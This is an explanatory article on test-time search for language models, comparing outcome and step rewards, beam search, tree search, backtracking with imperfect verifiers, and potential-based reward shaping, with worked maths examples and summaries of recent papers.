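# Are intermediate step rewards needed for test-time search in language models?

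## What are test-time search, outcome rewards and step rewards?

Test-time search is a family of methods for getting better answers from a language model after training. These methods have the model generate several complete or partial solutions, then use a score to choose among them. An outcome reward is a score for a finished solution, while a step reward is a score for an intermediate step, such as one line of working in a math problem. Step rewards usually take more work to obtain, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how much they help.

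The gains from search can be large. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) compares two Qwen2.5 models on three mathematics datasets. The model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), helped by a search that scored every step, was about as accurate as the one with 32 billion. The paper also distinguishes two ways of using extra compute on a problem. In the internal way, the model writes one very long chain of reasoning. Test-time search is the external way, in which a program outside the model collects many attempts and sorts them.

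### How a model writes a solution, and how to search among solutions

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A hundred runs on the same problem can therefore give many different solutions, some right and some wrong.

Most work on mathematics treats each line of a solution as one step. For a model that operates a computer, a step is an action such as running a command. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes the mathematical case as something like a one-player game. The position is the prefix, which consists of the problem x and the steps written so far, (x, a₁, …, aₕ₋₁). A move is the next step aₕ, which the model samples at random given the prefix and adds to the end of it to form the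 new position. The search procedures below differ mainly in when they pause generation to get a score.

In **best-of-N**, the model independently writes N complete solutions without interruption. A scorer then gives each one a number, and the program returns the solution with the highest score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used this method with N = 100.

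**Majority voting** needs no scorer. The program counts the final answers and returns the most common one. This works well unless the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If 30 of 100 solutions are right but 40 share the same wrong answer, the vote picks the wrong answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used a weighted vote, in which each solution counts in proportion to its score. Three solutions that give the answer 140, with scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, would lose to a single solution that gives 147 with a score of 0.9.

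**Beam search** asks for a score after every step. In the version that Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, ran, one setting goes like this:

1. The model writes 16 different first steps.
2. The scorer rates all 16, and the program keeps the best 4.
3. From each of those 4 prefixes the model writes 4 different next steps, which makes 16 prefixes again.
4. The program repeats the scoring and pruning until the solutions end, or until 40 rounds have passed, and then chooses among the finished solutions.

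For a ten-step solution, that means 160 scores, compared with 16 for best-of-16. The program never returns to a prefix it has discarded. Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, in which the model first writes up to k further steps from each candidate prefix, and the scorer's rating at the end of those steps becomes the prefix's score. They count this as k + 1 times the computation of plain beam search.

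**Monte Carlo tree search** (MCTS), which comes from game-playing programs, can return to earlier steps and try other branches. It keeps a tree with the problem at the root and a possible step on each branch, and repeats four operations. *Selection* moves down from the root, choosing a branch at each fork. A common rule picks the branch with the largest q + c√(ln N / n), where q is the branch's average result so far, n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to the fork, and c is a constant. The second term is large for rarely visited branches, so the search keeps returning to them. In *expansion*, the model writes a new step at the bottom of the path. A *rollout* continues from that step to the end of a solution. *Backpropagation* carries the result back up the path and updates the averages along it.

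*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists some MCTS systems that rate partial solutions with a trained model and others that reward only finished solutions, for instance by running a finished program against tests. Systems of the second kind still give each partial solution a value, which is the average outcome of the finished solutions reached from it. The search can use these averages to decide which partial solutions to extend, without anyone having judged a partial solution directly.

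In **repeated revision**, the model reads its previous attempt and writes another. The program can check a score after each attempt or only at the end. Accepting the last attempt without checking it is risky. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise and found that it changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its training examples had shown only wrong attempts followed by a right one, so its training didn't cover leaving a correct answer unchanged. They therefore chose an answer from the whole chain of attempts, by vote or by score.

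### Scoring the end, scoring the steps

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) lists several sources for the score: human judgement, fixed rules, tools such as compilers, reference knowledge, trained models, and the language model's criticism of its own output. A proof checker or a good set of program tests comes close to a perfect verifier, one that never misjudges a finished solution. Ordinary word problems with no recorded answer have no such check, so researchers train a model to judge the solutions instead.

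Today's outcome reward models (ORMs) descend from a verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained at OpenAI. They published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. For every training problem, they sampled 100 solutions, marked each right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the mark. A 6-billion-parameter model with the verifier choosing among its samples did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

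A year later, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of outcome rewards and step rewards, on the same problems. A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps. To get these labels, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. Every step before it received the label "correct", and that step and all later ones received "incorrect".

A GSM8K problem shows the difference. A kennel has 3 German Shepherds and 2 bulldogs. A shepherd eats 5 kg of food a day and a bulldog eats 3 kg. How much food do the dogs need in a week? The right answer is (15 + 6) × 7 = 147 kg. Suppose that in the second line of its solution, a model adds where it should multiply. The labels in the table follow the rule of Uesato and colleagues. The scores are invented but typical of a good scorer.

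| Step | Label | PRM score | ORM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg a day. | correct | 0.97 | |
| 2. The bulldogs eat 2 + 3 = 5 kg a day. | incorrect | 0.08 | |
| 3. Together they eat 15 + 5 = 20 kg a day. | incorrect | 0.06 | |
| 4. In a week they need 20 × 7 = 140 kg. | incorrect | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The arithmetic in lines 3 and 4 is right, but both lines count as incorrect because they depend on line 2. In best-of-N, the two scorers would have the same effect here, since both would rank this solution at the bottom. In beam search, the PRM could stop the solution after line 2, before the model generates lines 3 and 4.

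Outcome and step rewards can also disagree about a finished solution. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model must work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly gets 6 a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by 2 to get the right answer, 12. An ORM's training label for this solution is "correct", but a PRM's labels would show a mistake. Which label is better depends on whether one wants a correct answer or correct reasoning.

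An ORM can also score a partial solution. The verifiers in both of these early papers output a number after every token or every step, even when their labels came only from final answers. In that case, training applied the final answer's label to every position. The "outcome" in the name refers to the source of the labels and to the model's usual use, which is scoring finished solutions.

### Three meanings of "step reward"

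Papers use "step reward" for three quantities, and a good score on one can be a bad score on another.

A step is *correct* if it is true and follows from what came before, regardless of who writes the rest of the solution.

The *value* of a prefix is the probability that a given model, continuing from that prefix, reaches the right final answer. In the notation of Setlur and colleagues, V(s) is this probability for prefix s, and Q(s, a) is the probability after the model has added step a to s. One can estimate value by sampling rollouts from the prefix. If 6 of 8 rollouts end correctly, the estimate is 0.75.

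*Advantage* is the change that one step makes to the forecast, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose a model solves the kennel problem 60% of the time when it starts from scratch. Here are three possible first lines of its solution, again with invented numbers.

| First line | Correct? | Value afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 3 + 2 = 5 dogs in the kennel. | yes | 0.45 | −0.15 |
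| The shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 16 kg a day. | no | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| The shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg a day. | yes | 0.85 | +0.25 |

The count of dogs is correct but doesn't help solve the problem. It may even make the model more likely to multiply all five dogs by one dog's ration. The second line contains a mistake but sets out the right method, and this imaginary model often redoes the multiplication when it adds up the food. If the search has to choose between the two lines, it will keep the count of dogs if it scores them for correctness, and the line with the mistake if it scores them for value.

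This happens with real models too. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) checked by hand a sample of solutions in which a Qwen model had reached the right answer. A substantial share contained a faulty step, and the share was larger for harder problems. They conclude that a PRM should judge correctness and that a different kind of model should make forecasts. Setlur and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach an answer, so a search aimed at answers should reward progress. Both positions seem reasonable to me, but only because they serve different goals.

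A user who needs only the final answer can tolerate a mistake that the model later corrects, but the steps need to be correct if someone will read the working.

Value and advantage can also rank steps differently. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, beam search keeps the two prefixes with the highest value. It keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raised it by 0.20. This can happen when the first step started from a stronger position. For example, the first step might take a prefix from 0.70 to 0.65, while the second takes a weaker prefix from 0.30 to 0.50. If the values are exact and the search can keep only one prefix, the one at 0.65 is still the better choice. The argument for using advantage is that it helps exploration, because a search that always keeps the highest-value prefixes may fill its few places with variants of one idea.

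The advantages of all the steps in a solution add up to the final outcome (1 or 0) minus the value before the first step, because each step starts at the value where the previous one ended and the values in between cancel. In the kennel example, a right solution totals 1 − 0.60 = +0.40 and a wrong one −0.60, whatever steps they took. Exact advantages are therefore no more useful than exact outcomes for choosing between *finished* solutions. They can only help earlier, while the solution is under way, or in training, where they show which step deserves the credit.

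How to combine the step scores depends on what they measure. Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying them or taking the lowest makes sense if each is the probability that a step is correct. If each is instead a forecast of the final result, the last forecast already accounts for the earlier steps, and multiplying the forecasts counts the same uncertainty several times.

### Having a right answer and choosing it

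Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct, which researchers call coverage or pass@k, is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has probability p = 0.01 of being correct, 100 attempts include at least one correct answer 63% of the time, and 500 attempts do so 99.3% of the time. With p = 0.001, 100 attempts include a correct answer only 9.5% of the time.

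Averages over many problems climb more slowly than this formula might suggest. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the hardest problems. If half the problems in a test have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.001, the average p is about 0.05. If every problem had that average p, 50 attempts would cover 92.5% of them. In the mixed test, 50 attempts cover 99.5% of the easy half and 4.9% of the hard half, or about 52% overall.

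Coverage is the accuracy a perfect verifier would achieve. Without one, another method has to pick the correct solution from the samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. The paper also tested majority voting and reward models for choosing an answer, and the largest improvement any of them made over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Dividing these accuracies by coverage shows that this method chose correctly on about 49% of the problems that had a correct solution among 100 samples, and on about 42% of those that had one among 10,000.

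The gap is smaller with fewer samples, but it remains. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem on seven benchmarks. On average, at least one solution was right for 74.7% of problems, and majority voting picked a right answer for 66.2%.

The gap closes when a checker exists. Brown and colleagues also had a model attempt a set of real software repairs, using the projects' own tests as the check. The share of repairs solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt at each to 56% with 250.

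### Three separate questions

"Do we need step rewards?" can mean three things, and evidence on one of them often turns up as an argument about another.

*Does training a scorer require step labels?* This question concerns data and its cost, since people have to read solutions line by line to supply the labels. Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers. On GSM8K, the wrong-answer rate was 14.8% when an ORM chose among 96 solutions and 14.1% when a PRM did. Surprisingly, their ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the ORM's own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier to learn than working out the answer, and warn that this may be specific to this kind of mathematics. Lightman and colleagues revisited the question in 2023 with a much larger set of human step labels.

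*Does the search have to score prefixes?* This is about when the program consults the scorer, and it is independent of where the scorer's labels came from. All four combinations exist:

| | Scores finished solutions only | Scores prefixes along the way |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels from final answers** | Cobbe and colleagues rank 100 solutions | Snell and colleagues run beam search with values learned from rollouts |
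| **Labels from people judging steps** | Uesato and colleagues choose among 96 solutions with a PRM | Uesato and colleagues take the best of 96 candidate steps, then continue, to make training data |

Best-of-N scores solutions only after they are complete, so a PRM's success there is no evidence that scoring prefixes during search helps. In early experiments by Uesato and colleagues, choosing after every step at test time raised the error rate by one to two percentage points compared with choosing among whole solutions.

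More search can lower accuracy when the scorer makes mistakes, whether it scores outcomes or steps. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell. They attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, since sampling more solutions produces more of these. Beam search carries the same risk at every step. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) changed only the scorer, keeping the models and the search procedure fixed. When the scorer was perplexity, which measures how predictable a model's text is to the model itself, widening the beam from one prefix to four left a Qwen model's accuracy unchanged and lowered a Llama model's by 5.4 points and a Mistral model's by 3.9. With a PRM as the scorer, the same widening raised Qwen from 71.7% to 75.1%, Llama from 59.2% to 65.4% and Mistral from 42.3% to 51.2%.

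## How much search can scores on partial solutions save, and what do their errors cost?

A scorer of partial solutions that never made a mistake could make a hopeless search easy. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model that writes strings of D symbols, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the string of D zeros is correct. The paper measures a search by the number of times it calls the model, and each call produces one symbol.

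If the search can check only finished strings, it generates whole strings until one passes. Each string has a 1 in 2^D chance of being correct, so the search needs 2^D strings on average, or 2^D × D calls. If the search also has a perfect prefix check, which passes a prefix only if some continuation of it would be correct, it can test each symbol as soon as the model writes it and resample if the test fails. Each try has a 1 in 2 chance of passing, so each symbol takes two calls on average and the whole string takes 2D. For D = 20, that means 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

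Both searches need the coin to come up 0 twenty times. Without the prefix check, those 0s must come in a row, because a single 1 spoils the string and the search starts over.

### What a perfect prefix check has to contain

A cleverer algorithm can't always make up for a missing prefix check. Botta and colleagues prove this with a model that has a secret string of D − 1 bits built in. The model writes its first D − 1 bits at random. A finished string is correct if it contains an even number of ones, but the model's last bit makes that number odd unless the first D − 1 bits match the secret string. The answer must also be a string that the model could have written, so an algorithm can't submit a row of zeros. A wrong guess rules out only that one string, so any algorithm needs on the order of 2^(D−1) calls, or about half a million for D = 20. Botta and colleagues consider this a plausible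 obstacle in practice, since language models often behave unpredictably on long and unlikely strings.

A prefix check based only on the even-number rule would be useless here, because every unfinished string has some even continuation. The check must also take the model into account, as the value of a prefix does. Here, that value drops to zero as soon as the prefix differs from the secret string.

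Their other hardness result uses a knapsack problem instead of a secret. The task is to choose weights from a list so that they add up exactly to a target. The model again picks each symbol of the string by a fair coin flip, where 1 means taking the corresponding weight and 0 means leaving it. A finished string is easy to check by adding up the chosen weights, but finding a correct one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

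A perfect prefix check would make the same problem easy, since two checks per weight would be enough. But such a check would be hard to build. Suppose the weights are 4, 7, 9 and 15 and the target is 20. Judging the prefix "take 4" means finding out whether some of 7, 9 and 15 add up to 16, which they do (7 + 9). Judging "leave 4" means finding out whether some of them add up to 20, which they don't. Each of these checks is itself a knapsack problem with one weight fewer. Building a fast, perfect prefix check is therefore as hard as finding a fast way to solve knapsack problems.

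The figure of 2D calls leaves out the computation needed for the check itself. This is trivial in the coin example, but in the knapsack problem the check accounts for all the computation. A trained scorer falls somewhere in between. Training it takes computation in advance, and it has to help on enough problems to save at least that much.

### Where the savings come from

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of the comparison. The search should draw solutions from a target distribution π*, which reweights the model's own distribution π_ref by the reward. This is a stronger requirement than finding one correct solution. With a pass-or-fail reward, π* is π_ref with the wrong solutions removed, so the correct ones keep their relative frequencies.

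They then define two coverage coefficients. (These are different from coverage in the sense of pass@k, and here a high number is bad.) The sequence-level coefficient compares whole solutions y, and the action-level coefficient compares single steps a after a prefix s:

C_seq = the largest value of π*(y) / π_ref(y)

C_act = the largest value of π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)

The compute needed to sample whole solutions until one passes grows with C_seq. With exact values, a search can instead build a solution of H steps one step at a time, using compute that grows with C_act × H. The probability of a whole solution is the product of H step probabilities, so C_seq can be as large as the product of H step ratios. In the coin example, the target gives each correct symbol probability 1 and the model gives it 1/2, so the ratio is 2 at every step, C_act = 2 and C_seq = 2^H. Rohatgi and colleagues also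 prove that a method that can only sample from the model and look up final rewards needs compute on the order of C_seq.

For pass-or-fail problems, the definitions imply that C_seq is 1/p, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt, and that C_act is the largest factor by which a single step can raise the value. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, C_seq is about 1.7, so even a perfect prefix scorer could save very little search.

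When a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, the saving from scoring partial solutions depends on which steps are difficult. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, sampling whole solutions takes about 10,240 steps on average, and a search with a perfect prefix check takes 20. If instead the first step requires an idea that the model has once in 1,024 tries and the other nine steps are routine, the search still has to sample the first step about 1,024 times. It saves only the nine steps that would have followed each failure, so the total is about 1,033 steps and the saving is tenfold. The enormous savings in the theory require difficulty spread over many steps and a scorer that can recognise the correct step at each point.

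### When the checker is right and the results are still skewed

A yes-or-no prefix check can distort the distribution of results even when it makes no mistakes. Botta and colleagues give an example in which a fair coin picks each symbol, 0 or 1, and a string must contain at least one 0. Seven three-symbol strings are valid, and the target distribution gives each of them probability 1/7. The step-by-step search accepts everything until the last symbol, because a 0 could still come. If the first two symbols are both 1, the check then forces the third to be 0. The string 110 therefore comes up with probability 1/4, and each of the other six with probability 1/8.

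The same thing happens with real language. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for a one-sentence story without the letter "e". The usual method for such constraints, which blocks any token that would break the rule, produced a story about a party and two "hamburgars". The check correctly allowed the beginning of the word, since some continuation without an "e" always exists, but it didn't detect that the model was heading for a word it would have to misspell. A value would have detected this, because it measures how likely the model is to finish properly, not just whether it could.

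### Small errors over many steps

A score that estimates the value avoids the problem with a yes-or-no check. At each step, the search multiplies the model's probability for every possible next step by the score of the resulting prefix, then draws the next step in proportion to these products. If the scores are exact, the finished solutions follow π* exactly. Trained scores have errors, and two constructed examples from Rohatgi and colleagues show different ways these errors can harm the search.

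In the first example, the model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, each with probability 1/3, and a string is valid if it contains no c. The correct method would choose a and b equally often. If the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10% and is otherwise accurate, the search chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%.

Over 400 steps, that makes 209.5 a's on average instead of 200. The standard deviation of the count, which measures how much it varies by chance, is 10, so the error raises the average by about one standard deviation. Over 10,000 steps, the error raises the average by 238 while the standard deviation is only 50, so the search would almost never produce a typical string from the target distribution. In general, the shift, measured in standard deviations, grows with the error times the square root of the length.

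Every one of these strings is still valid, because the scorer gives zero to any prefix that contains a c. Someone who needs only one valid string therefore loses nothing. But some strings are overrepresented, which matters if the user wants variety or plans to select among the results by a further standard that those strings may not meet.

In the second example, the scorer's errors do lower the reward. The model writes zeros and ones at random, and the reward is the fraction of ones. The target distribution gives each symbol a 73% chance of being a 1. The scorer gives each prefix the true value of that prefix without its last symbol. Both options for the next symbol therefore get the same score, so the search chooses at random and ends up with 50% ones instead of 73%, even though no score is wrong by more than a factor of two.

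A scorer may detect a mistake only after the model has continued past it, because a completed sentence or calculation is often easier to judge than one that has stopped halfway.

But Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors stay bounded, regardless of the solution's length, if the scores are consistent with one another. Scores are consistent when each prefix's score equals the average score of its possible continuations, weighted by the model's probabilities. They are then the exact values for a slightly different target, which the search matches exactly. Ordinary training doesn't produce this consistency because it fits each prefix's score separately.

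Search can also fail when the scores are exact. In another of their examples, a solution has 20 binary symbols. If the first symbol is 1, the reward is always about 0.002. If the first symbol is 0, the reward is 1 if the last ten symbols are all zeros and 0 otherwise. For the first ten steps, the value after a 1 is twice the value after a 0. Beam search with up to 512 places therefore keeps only prefixes that start with 1, and always ends with a reward of about 0.002. Sampling in proportion to π* would get the full reward at least a third of the time.

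The example depends on a reward that comes in degrees. With a pass-or-fail reward and exact values, a beam search that considers every possible next step can't fail in this way. A prefix's value is the average of its next steps' values, so at least one next step has a value as high as the prefix's, and the best value in the beam never falls. That value starts above 0 and must end at 0 or 1, so it ends at 1. When beam search fails on mathematics problems marked right or wrong, as it has in experiments at equal compute, the cause must be errors in the scores or good steps that the model never proposed.

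### A search that can erase steps

The late scorer in the second example doesn't help the search choose a symbol, but one step later its score shows whether the choice was good. A forward-only search can't use that information, but a search that can go back could.

Botta and colleagues tried a simple version. When their trained checker rejects a prefix, the program erases the last B tokens and the model rewrites them, this time taking the most likely token at each position. This can happen at most Q times. Someone has to choose B, Q and the rejection threshold, and these choices affect the results.

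Rohatgi and colleagues replace such rules with a random walk, which they call VGB. One can picture all possible solutions as a tree, with the empty prefix at the root and the finished solutions at the ends of the branches. The walk starts at the root and repeats the following:

1. It gives the option of erasing the last step a weight equal to the score of the current prefix.
2. It gives each possible next step a weight equal to the model's probability for that step times the score of the prefix it would lead to.
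3. With probability 1/2 it stays where it is, a technicality that the proof needs. Otherwise it draws one of the options in proportion to the weights and moves there.
4. After a fixed number of moves it stops. If it has stopped at a finished solution, it returns that solution, and if not, it runs again.

At the root there is nothing to erase, and at a finished solution there is nothing to add.

When the scores are exact, the weights in step 2 add up to the weight in step 1, so the walk is as likely to erase a step as to add one. When the current prefix has a higher score than its continuations justify, the walk is more likely to erase. With the late scorer from the second example, each time the walk moves, it erases the last symbol with probability 65% if that symbol is 0 and 41% if it is 1. The zeros gradually disappear, even though the scorer never helps the walk choose which symbol to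 add.

In the long run, a walk of this kind uses each connection in the tree in proportion to that connection's weight. A finished solution is connected only to its last prefix, and the weight of that connection depends only on the model's probability for the solution and on the solution's final score. If the final scores are exact, the walk therefore visits finished solutions in exactly the proportions of π*. Errors in the scores of partial solutions change only how long the walk takes to settle into these proportions.

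The main theorem assumes that the reward for finished solutions is exact and that the score of every prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. The number of moves then grows roughly with H² × (1 + ε)⁴. The H² arises because a walk that goes forwards and backwards equally often needs about H² moves to cover a distance of H. When the walk stops, it may have only about one chance in H of being at a finished solution, so the total number of moves is closer to H³, although a known modification brings it back to H². For H = 20, ignoring constant factors, the search takes 400 to 8,000 moves, compared with about a million whole strings in the coin example. Building the solution step by step without going back would take only about 20 steps, but it has no protection against errors in the scores.

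A second theorem doesn't need the exact final reward and requires the scores to be accurate only on average over prefixes of solutions drawn from π*. It guarantees only that the walk gives most of the solutions in π* a probability that isn't much smaller than it should be, and the bound on the number of moves rises to about H⁵.

Later papers have built on VGB. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) treats it as a special case of a larger family of random processes that can rewind to earlier states. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts it to models that generate continuous data by removing noise in stages. With a scorer deliberately made very inaccurate, the distance between the samples and the target fell from 2.78 to 1.07 as the walk went on, compared with 1.00 for an exact scorer. Methods that keep a population of candidates and never go back still produced samples in the wrong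 proportions. For reasoning problems, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) similarly uses noisy scores to set the odds of accepting a step instead of always taking the highest-scoring step.

### How accurate the scores have to be

The theorems require scores to be accurate as ratios to the true values. Suppose the true value of a prefix is 0.001. A score of 0.002 is off by a factor of two, which VGB can tolerate. A score of 0 has the same absolute error, 0.001, but the walk will never enter that prefix, so it will miss any correct solution that begins with it.

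Standard training methods control the difference between score and value, not the ratio. Rohatgi and colleagues show that keeping this difference small may help the search very little. For example, suppose the only correct answer is one string of 40 random bits, and a scorer gives 0 to every prefix of up to 20 bits and is exact after that. The true value of a correct 20-bit prefix is 1 in 2^20, so the scorer is never wrong by more than about one in a million. But it gives no guidance for the first 20 bits, so the search has to guess them, which takes about a million attempts.

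Rohatgi and colleagues also show that it isn't enough for the scores to be accurate on average over the model's own solutions, even if accuracy is measured by ratios. On a hard problem, almost none of those solutions begin correctly, so a scorer can be badly wrong about the few prefixes that lead to an answer and still have an excellent average. This is a problem because scorers are usually trained on rollouts from the model, which contain very few examples of those prefixes when the problem is hard. They leave open when ordinary training produces scores good enough for their theorems.

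### What happened with brackets and Python tests

Both teams tested their methods on strings of brackets that must close in the right order, so [()] is valid and ([)] is not. They trained small language models on strings in which one type of bracket was much more common than the other. The models did well on similar strings but made more mistakes when a prompt was full of the rarer type.

Botta and colleagues trained a very simple checker on 441 strings that contained a mistake and 441 that didn't. On prefixes where the model had already gone wrong once, it completed 33% correctly on its own and 92% with the checker and up to four corrections of six symbols each. On 10,000 new prompts, the checker reduced the number of errors from 462 to 200. Blocking very unlikely tokens, as many programs already do, reduced the errors to 240 without the checker and 179 with it.

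Rohatgi and colleagues chose one prompt that was difficult for their model, trained a scorer for it, and generated 3,000 completions with each method. None of the methods could check the finished strings against the true rule.

| Method | Correct completions | Different correct completions | Steps per completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Step by step, in proportion to the scores | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
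| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each symbol | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |

Backtracking greatly improved accuracy but took 23 times as many steps. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, removed most of the extra steps. Choosing the best of eight candidates at every symbol was more accurate than VGB and took less computation, so it would have been enough for someone who wanted only one valid string. But it produced very few different strings, so VGB's advantage here was that it combined accuracy with variety.

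In another test on 12 difficult prompts, the programs could check finished strings against the true rule. Writing whole strings until one was valid took 604 steps on average, and VGB took 416, though VGB was slower on two of the prompts. These strings are short, and the model's success rate on the prompts was between 1% and 10%, so the theory doesn't predict a very large saving.

The step counts also leave out the compute used to train the scorer. For the prompt in the table, the scorer learned from 10,000 completions of that same prompt. At a success rate of 2.8%, about 280 of them would already have been correct. The experiment is good evidence that going back repairs errors in the scores, but it doesn't show that the whole procedure saves compute.

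Another experiment tested scores that reveal mistakes late. The task used groups of four or five symbols, and a wrong choice was hard to detect until one symbol later. For much of the training, the scorer could detect mistakes only after they had been made, as in the constructed example. During that period, VGB found valid strings in less wall-clock time than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with string length.

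The results on code were more modest. Botta and colleagues had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, write 800 test cases for a simple Python function that adds an item to a list. They counted the test cases that were correct and distinct. Ordinary sampling scored 66.0%, and backtracking with a trained checker scored 71.4%. Backtracking with random scores reached only 66.3%, so the benefit came from the checker's scores and not from the rewriting itself. A perfect checker reached only 71.9%, so a better checker would hardly have helped, apparently because the remaining errors were the model's own.

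Rohatgi and colleagues used a similar task, with a ground-truth check on finished test cases, and tested whether the results had the right distribution. VGB matched the correct distribution of list lengths more closely than step-by-step sampling did, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2. The two methods did about equally well on the types of objects in the lists and the number of different test cases.

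### Step rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

In these experiments, the scores guided a search while the model itself stayed the same. Using step scores as rewards in training creates another danger, because the model may learn to collect the step rewards instead of solving the problem. For example, a simulated cyclist learning to ride to a goal can collect endless rewards by riding in circles if it is rewarded for getting closer but not penalized for moving away.

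Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. One first assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. In the case of a language model, a state is a prefix. For each move from s to s′, the learner then receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With this extra reward, the behaviour that was best before is still the best. The cyclist would lose on the way out exactly what it had gained on the way in. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: extra rewards of any other form may make worse behaviour optimal, unless one knows more about the environment.

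The proof is simplest with γ = 1. The intermediate potentials cancel over a whole solution, just as the values do when one adds up advantages. *TACO* (2026), which applies the idea to models that use tools, states that the total reward changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting point. This change is the same for every solution to the problem, so it can't affect which solution is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that the potential must be zero at the end of every episode. Otherwise a solution could keep the credit for a promising approach even if its answer is wrong.

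The potentials don't have to be accurate. Suppose the starting point has a potential of 0.6, and a bad scorer gives the next two prefixes of a correct solution 0.2 and 0.9. The extra rewards are −0.4, +0.7 and, for the last step, −0.9. With the outcome reward of 1, the total is 0.4. The total would be the same whatever scores the two prefixes got, and every wrong solution has a total of −0.6.

If every correct line instead earns a bonus of 0.1, a right answer in four lines scores 1.4, while twenty true but pointless lines followed by a wrong answer score 2.0. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts, and that even a single bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score highest.

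If the potential is the value of a prefix, the extra reward for a step equals its advantage, except at the last step, where the outcome reward has to be added to get the advantage. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes this as an ideal for training models to write proofs that a computer can check. The potential is higher along a proof without errors and collapses at the first mistake. The true value isn't available, however, and the paper presents the theorem as a guide to good step rewards, not as a guarantee. *TACO* includes a similar caveat, because its training method rescales the rewards within groups of attempts, which the theorem doesn't cover.

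The theorem means that step rewards of this kind don't change the goal of training, which the outcome reward already defines. They can still make learning much faster, because a model that rarely reaches a correct answer rarely gets any other feedback. In search, however, bad scores can change the result. A wrong potential cancels out by the end of a finished solution, but a beam search that drops a good prefix because of it never finishes that solution.

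## Can step scores be learned from final outcomes alone?

Step scores can be learned without labels for individual steps. A program can check the final answers of many solutions and use the results to estimate how promising each step was. A scorer trained this way predicts success rather than whether a step is correct, but that prediction is what a search for right answers needs. The harder questions are how much data this takes and which prediction to use.

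### Labelling steps with rollouts

The most direct method is to have the model complete each prefix several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose a program cuts a solution after its third step and has the model finish it 8 times. If 3 of the 8 continuations reach the right answer, the estimated value of the prefix is 3/8 = 0.375. The program does the same after the other steps, for many solutions, and labels each prefix with either its estimated value or a mark of "good" if at least one continuation succeeded. It then trains a PRM to predict these labels, so that at test time the PRM can score a prefix without any continuations. Math-Shepherd (Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known example of this method.

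Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of a prefix's value. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) notes that an estimate from W independent rollouts has variance V(1 − V)/W, where V is the prefix's value. For an estimate of 0.375 from eight rollouts, the standard error is about 0.17, so the true value could easily be 0.25 or 0.5. Advantages are harder to measure because each is the difference between two values that must both be estimated. Measuring an advantage with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 190 rollouts from each of the two prefixes.

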